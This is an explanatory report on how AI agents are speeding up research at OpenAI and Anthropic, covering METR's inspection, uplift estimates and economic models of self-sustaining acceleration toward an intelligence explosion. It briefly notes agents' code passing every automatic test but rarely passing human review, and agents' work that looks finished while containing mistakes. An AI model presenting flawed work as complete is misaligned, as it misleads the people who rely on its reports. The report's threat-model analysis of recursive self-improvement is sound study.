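In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. The company uses this term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026). Agents contributed to every stage of research but rarely did high-level planning.

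By mid-August, OpenAI's agents logged 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every eight hours its research staff worked. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. In June, the agents' total was still lower than the staff's. KultureGeek's *OpenAI affirme disposer d'un stagiaire de recherche automatisé* explains that the measure adds up the time of agents running in parallel. If four agents each spend two hours on the same bug, they use a full agent-workday whether or not any of them fixes it.

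Use of agents grew quickly in the autumn. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that in October each researcher ran 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that more than a tenth of researchers had at least 16 agents running at once. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000.

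In its November report, OpenAI estimated how often the agents finished a task with no human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

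These are percentages of the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so they do not mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. OpenAI warns that part of the increase may come from changes in what people delegate. At the rates above, if a team gave its agents equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks, the agents would succeed 52% of the time. If the team switched to giving them four-fifths monitoring tasks, the success rate would rise to 68% with no improvement in the agents. Changes in delegation could also make the increase understate how much the agents improved, because people tend to try harder tasks on a tool they have come to trust.

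People also had to step in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the six months before the September report, according to KultureGeek. Agents' work can also look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

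OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments as well, and the number per active experimenter reached a record in August. But OpenAI had also given them more computing power, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the agents.

### Who had the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra?

An agent can finish many tasks without choosing any of them. To learn how the work was chosen, OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind its two latest models came from.

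For GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named, though AI models had helped implement the ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, pretraining researchers described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had identified key insights. Another had come up with the main idea alone, but it only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models, Infobae reports.

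This is more useful evidence about displacement than the hours or the success rates, but there isn't much of it. The difference between the two models is based on what a few people remembered about their own work, and most people remember their own contributions best. The change that Codex suggested would probably not appear on a list of central ideas, but the researcher's idea might have failed without it.

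The researchers generally thought they were still better than the agents at picking ideas. Some complained that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop" that people had to check closely before running anything at scale. One pretraining researcher agreed that people had the advantage but had no confidence that it would last.

### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic also calculated that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

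Anthropic later published a broader measure, in which Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. Infobae explains that Claude leads a task if it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran entirely without people.

By these definitions, Claude is a long way from displacing Anthropic's researchers. Even in the 26% of the work that it leads, a person still gives the instruction and watches what happens. That percentage is also a poor measure of progress toward full automation, because the remaining work may be harder and research tasks differ greatly in importance. A decision about the design of the next model could matter more than a hundred bug fixes, so a company could automate most of its tasks while people still made nearly all the choices that determined its progress.

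### What METR found inside Anthropic

An outside nonprofit has checked whether all this activity produces better models any faster. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a group in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI systems, published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The inspection ran for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

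METR's inspectors saw much that outsiders never see. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it was shown, which includes test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, and headcounts. METR also had data on which employees were responsible for past progress, and it interviewed about 15 people.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make about two years of its earlier progress in one year.

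That interval covers only one way of analyzing the scores. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR suggests that the figure may have fallen because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Overall, METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old pace.

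Part of the evidence comes from models the public cannot use. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An earlier estimate in Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included newer models. Anyone who looks only at released models will therefore see less acceleration.

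OpenAI's figures suggest a much smaller change. Frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the index since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimated from late 2024. The comparison is rough because the two estimates use different versions of the index and cover overlapping periods, but it is a good reason not to assume that every leading company has sped up as much as Anthropic.

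### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

Anthropic's models could have improved faster for reasons other than AI agents. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but it thinks other non-AI causes played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, it attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace of improvement rose to 1.9 times what it was, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times what it was.

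The 80% figure is a judgment, and METR calls it very uncertain. Anthropic's staff told the inspectors that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, interprets METR's conclusions to mean that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

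Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and METR writes that it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that material. McCandlish concedes that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up too. Even with the full evidence, researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of it.

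Anthropic has been more cautious in public than in private about how much AI speeds up its research. In April, it put the acceleration "well short of" a doubling. In its public risk report in August, it wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version also gave an estimate just under two, but added that the figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR concluded that the public report understated what was happening, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

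The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The index may exaggerate the improvement, since it measures tasks whose answers are easy to check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the tasks agents can complete in real work are much shorter than the forecasts imply, and that the gap has been widening. OpenAI's 46% is consistent with this, since its agents still fail on about half of the jobs that would take a person a morning. METR acknowledges the problem and adds that progress from 2023 to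 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later pace look fast.

### Can people tell how much AI speeds them up?

Anthropic's employees give a far higher figure than METR does. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

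METR had good reason to be wary of such answers. In 2025, it ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The models in that trial are long out of date, so its result doesn't show how AI affects programmers now. METR followed it with a trial of 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. By February 2026, the data suggested that newer models did speed developers up, but the trial could no longer measure by how much (METR, 2026). Developers had come to like working with AI so much that they were unwilling to take part if they might have to do tasks without it. If developers enter only the tasks they wouldn't mind doing by hand, the trial leaves out the ones where AI helps most.

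METR then turned to surveys, in which a wide range of engineers and researchers reported producing, on average, about twice as much with AI as without it. Surveys avoid the problem of who takes part in a trial, but people may again misremember how long their work took. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and criticized its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a "no".

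OpenAI surveyed 101 people in its research organization about what their team would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output were proportional to its size, six people with agents would produce as much as ten without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person. That estimate is crude, because people don't contribute equally and a team can more easily manage without colleagues for only three months. But if agents really let one researcher do the work of 12, teams ought to be willing to give up far more than 40% of their people.

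Some of the disagreement may arise because people understand the question differently. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a strict definition, under which a fourfold uplift means that AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee could do four hours of meetings, thinking, coding and writing in each hour without it. In April, Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached this level, though staff there were reporting a fourfold gain. An employee who gets a dashboard from an agent in an hour may honestly report saving two weeks, even though nobody would have spent two weeks building it without AI.

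### Estimating uplift from code

Uplift can also be estimated from code output, without relying on self-reports. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per person. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that the new code is as good as the old. In a standard economic model, uplift is then 8^0.5, or about 2.8, where the exponent is coding's share of the job.

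The answer hardly depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily extra code makes up for less of a researcher's other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers who code faster will spend the time they save on thinking and planning, so they must code extremely fast to produce eight times as much code. If code is a good substitute, they will spend more of the day coding, so a smaller increase in speed is enough.

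| How easily code replaces other work (σ) | Coding speed, compared with before AI | Share of time spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Well (2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

Kwa settles on about 2.5, since AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree. The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the same was true at Anthropic, the real increase in code was about 4.4 times and the uplift was close to two. Researchers may also be writing code they would never have bothered with before, such as a web page for watching their agents run. But AI also helps with reading, planning and analysis. If it made that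 work even 1.3 times as fast, the estimate of 2.8 would rise to 3.2.

Counts of code can also be misleading. When METR (2025) had an AI agent attempt some of the tasks from its 2025 trial, the code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review. Newer agents are much better, but a line count still doesn't distinguish good code from bad.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

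Faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments. Kwa uses a formula suggested by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the speed of research is labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI multiplies labor by 2.83 and compute stays the same, research goes 1.77 times as fast. To double the speed of research, AI would have to multiply labor by about 3.5. This could explain how Anthropic's staff were getting far more done in the spring of 2026 while the company still denied that AI had doubled its pace.

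By the same formula, a 12-fold uplift makes research nearly four times as fast, so experiments alone can't explain the gap between the Slack polls and METR's doubling. Cotra (2026) explains the rest of it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the inspection.

Faster researchers speed up the search for better methods, but not the growth in the computing power used for training. If each used to provide half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double, since the average of three and one is two. Cotra thinks two to three times is a reasonable range.

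Finding new methods takes both labor and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each new method takes more work to find. She therefore estimates that doubling the pace might now require an uplift of around ten times, which is close to what Anthropic's staff report.

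Her calculation can also start from the uplift reported in the polls. If labor and experiments are equally important, a 12-fold uplift makes the search for methods about 3.5 times as fast. If methods provide half of all progress, overall progress becomes about 2.2 times as fast, before accounting for the easy ideas running out. An employee could therefore be right about a 12-fold gain even if the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

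This means the polls could be right, but it supports them only weakly, because the uplift needed depends heavily on how much experiments matter. If labor counted for three-quarters of the search and experiments for one-quarter, tripling the speed would take an uplift of only about 4.3 instead of nine. A doubled pace therefore fits a wide range of uplifts. Anthropic's polls are at the high end of that range, and Kwa's estimate, which covers an earlier period and only AI's help with coding, is below it. METR saw internal data on algorithmic progress and on how much AI sped up particular work, which could narrow the range, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit.

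## Does each generation of AI speed up the next?

A doubled pace of progress, such as METR estimated for Anthropic, could be a one-time gain or the start of a process in which each model arrives sooner than the last. The two would look similar for about the first year. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish them by asking whether AI progress would keep speeding up if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. If it would, they call the acceleration self-sustaining. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth so fast that capability would reach infinity in a finite time.

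### Research before AI could help

Cunningham and colleagues start with a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it is

Ȧ = L^λ × A^φ

where A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is how fast it is rising, and L is the number of researchers. The exponents are elasticities. If a company hires 1% more researchers, Ȧ rises by λ%. If efficiency is already 1% higher, Ȧ changes by φ%. The value of φ is high when old discoveries make new ones easier, and low or negative when researchers have already found the easy ones.

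If λ is 1 and φ is 0, a team of fixed size adds the same amount to A every year. Efficiency rises from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, but its growth rate falls from 100% to 50% to 33%. A team of fixed size could make the growth rate rise only if φ were above 1. Economists have found values well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and estimates for software and AI are also below 1.

AI companies have kept improving their algorithms by putting more and more into research. In Jones's model, the growth rate of efficiency then settles at r times the growth rate of research effort, where r = λ/(1 − φ). Cunningham and colleagues call r the return to research. When r is 1, a company that triples its research effort every year also triples its efficiency every year.

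### The loop from capability back to research

Cunningham and colleagues then let AI contribute to research, so the company's research effort now includes people, AI agents and the computing power for experiments. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, which adds to the research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms.

Let k be the percentage rise in capability when efficiency rises by 1%, and m the percentage rise in research effort when capability rises by 1%. A 1% gain in efficiency then raises research effort by m × k percent, which raises Ȧ by λ × m × k percent. The same gain also changes Ȧ directly, by φ%. Efficiency grows at an increasing rate if these effects add up to more than 1%:

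φ + λ × m × k > 1

Subtracting φ from both sides and dividing by 1 − φ gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

r × m × k > 1

The product on the left is the strength of the loop. It is the return to research, times how strongly research effort responds to capability, times how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency.

Burtsev (2026) derives a closely related condition in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. AI progress amplifies itself when each gain leads to a larger gain in the next development cycle, much as a disease spreads when its reproduction number is above one, meaning that each patient infects more than one other person.

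### Why full automation is not enough

An intelligence explosion depends on whether research effort grows fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty of finding improvements, not on whether people still work in the laboratory. I. J. Good, by contrast, thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines.

In a hypothetical company where AI does all the research, each tripling of algorithmic efficiency takes three times as much work as the one before. Whether each generation of AI speeds up the next depends on how much more research the new model can do than the old one.

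| Research effort after each tripling of efficiency | Months taken by successive triplings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 12, 18, 27, 41 | Progress slows down |
| Triples | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Progress continues at a steady rate |
| Quadruples | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | Infinitely many triplings within 48 months |

The company has no human workers in any of the three cases, but only the last case leads to Good's intelligence explosion. Even then, the company would hit some physical limit long before the 48 months were up.

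People could also remain part of a self-sustaining loop. Burtsev points out that a company can pass AI's contributions efficiently into the next model while people still evaluate them, whereas a fully autonomous system might produce work that fails every evaluation. But automation still matters because, as long as some step needs a person, better models will eventually add little to the research of a company with a fixed staff, and m will fall toward zero.

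### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from public data. For r, they used a 2024 estimate that algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year. Staff numbers and the supply of chips had also been roughly tripling, so r is about 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so m is the proportional gain in research effort from one extra ECI point. In Epoch AI's data, models trained with three times as much computation score about seven points higher, which corresponds to a k of 6.5. They assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency would raise the score by the same amount.

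The condition becomes 1 × m × 6.5 > 1, so m must be above 0.154. Each ECI point therefore has to increase research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate m from experience, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, along with its coding agent Claude Code, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, that makes m equal to ln 4/16, or about 0.09 per point. The loop's strength is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.56, a little over half of what it would need.

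Even 0.56 is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also describes what people produce, while m refers to research effort as a whole. By Greenblatt's formula, which also counts experiments, quadrupling labor multiplies research effort by only 2.1. That would make the strength of the loop about 0.31.

### Does a twelvefold uplift reach the threshold?

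For the loop to sustain itself, research effort would have had to rise by a factor of exp(16/6.5), or about 12, over the same 16 points. By coincidence, 12 is also the average uplift that Anthropic's staff later reported in Slack polls.

The staff in those polls were using a newer model than Opus 4.8, and the threshold rises with the gain in capability. If the newer model scored 24 points above 3.7 Sonnet instead of 16, the threshold would be a 40-fold increase. The polls also asked about individual productivity rather than the speed of research, and by Greenblatt's formula, labor would have to rise about 90-fold to make research 12 times as fast. METR considered the polls very weak evidence even about individual productivity.

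However, an average since early 2025 could hide a recent increase in m. Cunningham and colleagues think m is probably rising, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The Slack polls are weak evidence of this too, since the reported uplift had doubled since Claude Mythos 5. If total research effort had really doubled, the loop would have passed the threshold as long as the newer model was less than 4.5 points better. If only labor had doubled, that limit would be 2.5 points. The polls are too unreliable to show whether either had doubled.

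### How fast are algorithms improving?

The value of r is also uncertain, because the threefold estimate covers only pretraining and is two years old. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year for the whole process of making a model.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data that make the higher figures more plausible. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than outsiders had usually guessed.

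Kaplan also compared models' ECI scores with their pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a base model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. The loss was almost the same for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly equal losses, but scored 127 and 149. If k is 6.5, that 22-point gain equals the gain from training with about 30 times more computation. Some of it came from the computation used in reinforcement learning, so better algorithms do not account for all of it.

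Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then began improving quickly. An estimate of algorithmic progress based on pretraining would have missed most of the progress in those three years.

The effect on r could be large. Epoch AI estimated that the best models were gaining about 14 ECI points a year. With k at 6.5, that means algorithmic efficiency and training computation together grew 8.6-fold a year. If training computation grew 4.5-fold, in line with its average since 2010, efficiency less than doubled. If training computation hardly grew, efficiency rose more than eightfold, and r would be close to 2 as long as research effort was still tripling. The loop would then need only 8% more research effort per point, and the fourfold uplift would be enough.

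But research effort has probably been growing faster as well. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency improved quickly because companies put much more into research, r could still be near 1. Comparing 9% with 15% therefore makes the conclusion that the loop is too weak look more secure than it is.

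### Limits on experiments

Kaplan's figures weaken one objection to self-sustaining acceleration, that better models require ever larger training runs. His Anthropic colleague Sam McCandlish expects that progress could keep speeding up without much larger runs as AI takes on more research into algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. But researchers still need chips to test their ideas, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

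How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. The table shows how research effort changes when a company adds AI labor but no computing power, assuming labor and experiments start out equally important.

| How easily labor replaces experiments (σ) | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well (2) | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |
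| Moderately (1) | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| Poorly (0.5) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

In the bottom row, a company that already has ten times the labor would get only 0.09% more research from 1% more labor, so a loop that was strong at first would soon be barely noticeable.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to determine which row is right by fitting two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labor replaces experiments fairly easily. The other model assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, and in it labor is a poor replacement. The choice between the two depends on how well small experiments predict what will work in a full-sized AI model, and data on four companies can't settle that.

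### Gains that depend on scale

Some methods work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network at a time. It might raise efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run but fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that pretraining algorithms had improved 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale.

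If new methods help only in larger training runs, some of the progress that economists credit to algorithms would stop when computing power stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of algorithms and T is training computation. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more chips.

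They also suggest a reason this might not stop the loop. Researchers may have found methods for large runs because companies kept building larger data centers. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs, as university laboratories already do.

Davidson thinks the problem is probably small. Comparing models made years apart overstates how much algorithms contributed, because some of the gains also needed a much larger training run. But Davidson guesses that companies compare methods every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time, so the error would be much smaller. Even if he is right, the threefold estimate behind r came from published models, not from companies' internal comparisons, so the error could still affect the calibration.

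### Data

AI can make some of its own training data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that a model can produce many math problems and keep only the answers verified as correct. Developers also build virtual environments in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Both methods work less well when it is hard to tell whether an answer is good.

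Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that the rest of the economy needs. AI could keep getting better at optimizing code, and so at building its successors, while its medical or business advice improved slowly for lack of data. The loop could then sustain itself without transforming the economy. But a narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, which would improve the broad abilities too.

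### Temporary spurts

A feedback loop can pass the threshold for a while and then weaken. Suppose a training run has two parts that each use half of the computation, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced that part's computation to zero, the whole run would be only twice as efficient. This is the weak-links argument applied to a single piece of software. Some parts also have a fixed limit. If the code that runs a model uses half of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast on the same chip.

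METR found signs of this in a test of how much AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Each 1% gain in speed by human contributors cost about $2,500 in labor. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but made hardly any further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. METR plotted the agents' progress from a single run, and a better model might go further.

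In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam finds a similar pattern when many agents work in parallel. More agents get through a set of problems faster, but when a problem is too hard for a few agents, adding more soon stops helping.

Burtsev shows how a period of acceleration could end this way. In his model, every research approach has a limit, and improvements get harder to find as researchers get close to it. In one version, progress is twice as hard halfway to the limit. A loop that started with a strength of 1.5 would have fallen to 0.75 by then, unless AI's contribution to research had grown. A new kind of AI model could raise the limit and start another period of acceleration.

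### Money as a second loop

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration assumes fixed computing power, but a company with a better model can earn more and buy more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study this economic loop together with the technological one in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, research in one field also raises productivity in others, as when AI helps design better chips. They conclude that the combined loops can offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas and produce explosive growth.

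In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the strengths of the loops add up. If the research loop has a strength of 0.56, money has to supply the other 0.44 to bring the total to 1. For that, each ECI point would have to raise a company's budget by about 7%, counting only the chips it buys for training. AI companies' revenue has been roughly tripling every year. If their models gain 14 points a year and those gains cause all of that growth, revenue rises by about 8% per point, which is just enough.

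That assumption is generous, because many customers would have started using AI even if the models had stayed the same. Also, one company can buy more chips without affecting the price, but if every company tries to, chip factories and power plants have to expand, which takes years and can meet resistance. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data center projects in the United States. The economic loop could therefore make AI progress speed up for a long time, but it gives little reason to expect an explosion within months.

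### How far away is the threshold?

Naam, a futurist and novelist, estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures are much closer to that threshold. A strength of 0.56 would have to rise 1.8-fold, and the lower figure of 0.31 about threefold.

Naam emphasizes how little AI can do unaided. In OpenAI's data for the first seven months of 2026, agents completed only 86% of the research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He expects AI to do research autonomously eventually, but because of diminishing returns, he doubts that even this would lead to runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough.

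A tenfold gap may also be easier to close than it sounds. The loop's strength is the product of three numbers, so the gap would close if each rose about 2.2-fold. For a fivefold gap, each would need to rise about 1.7-fold.

Some economists share Naam's doubts. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had sped up but each unit of it had become more expensive. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This lowers r, but the loop can still pass the threshold if m is high enough. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from useless to superhuman within a few years. If he is right, m could rise suddenly, and a calibration based on the past two years would give little warning.

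### How can progress double if the loop is too weak?

A loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster. Suppose its strength is 0.5, and new researchers and chips produce one unit of progress. That unit leads to another half unit, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the total approaches two units. As long as the company keeps adding researchers and chips at the same rate, it progresses twice as fast as it would without the loop. If it stops adding them, the extra gains shrink and progress slows.

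A loop of strength s eventually multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − s). METR's estimates for Anthropic imply a pace of 1.9 times the old one with AI and about 1.2 times without it. AI therefore raised the pace by a factor of 1.6, which would take a loop strength of about 0.38.

AI's share of the acceleration may be smaller than the 80% METR guessed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments too. Under Greenblatt's formula, research would be twice as fast if AI doubled Anthropic's research labor and the company also doubled its computing power, but only 1.46 times as fast if AI doubled the labor alone. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. If so, the strength of the loop would be less than about 0.24, which is close to the upper end of Naam's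 range.

These calculations assume that the pace has settled. If it is still rising, the loop is stronger than calculated. The pace can also double for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier 90% acceleration to April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI agents were of little use to researchers then.

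Slow progress would not prove that the loop is weak, either. Burtsev shows that when a loop is above the threshold, an extra gain can grow in each development cycle by a factor no larger than the loop's strength. With a strength of 1.1 and a new model every six months, the gain would take more than three and a half years to double. Outsiders might see nothing unusual for most of that time.

Looking at a single company may also miss some of the acceleration. Companies hire each other's staff and read each other's papers, so one company's discovery can speed up research at another. Suppose there are two companies, and each gain at one leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large at the same company and 0.5 times as large at its rival. Neither could sustain its own acceleration, but together they would have a strength of 1.1, which is above the 1 needed to sustain it.

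### The data that would settle it

AI companies have much of the information that economists need. To estimate r, Cunningham and colleagues want to know how much computation went into models released since 2024, and how companies divide research spending among people, experiments, data and running AI agents. They found no public data on spending on agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* begins to provide this kind of information by reporting how the company allocates its computing power and how much of its research AI performs. Companies could also test old and new algorithms in small and large training runs, which would show how much of their progress depends on scale.

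The role of experiments is harder to measure. A company could randomly give some teams more AI labor and others more computing power, but that would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice the computing power, or with both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost as much as doubling both, experiments are not much of a bottleneck.

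The most important unknown is m, the extra research effort that each gain in capability brings. We can't infer m from the fraction of research that AI leads, because AI could lead most of the work without getting much more of it done. A company could estimate m by giving different generations of its models to similar teams with equal staff and computing power, then comparing how much each team improves the company's algorithms. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a model that scored five points higher would have to help its team get at least 2.2 times as much research done.

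## What forecasters expected and what happened

No company has published a comparison like that, but forecasters on both sides have made predictions with dates and numbers. Most of those dates haven't arrived yet, though some forecasts can already be checked.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

In August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast. The first group was eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and the second was ten "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on general forecasting questions. The experts' median answer was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

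The question concerned effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms are twice as efficient, effective compute has risen fourfold. The forecasters had to say whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. If it grew tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years to match that.

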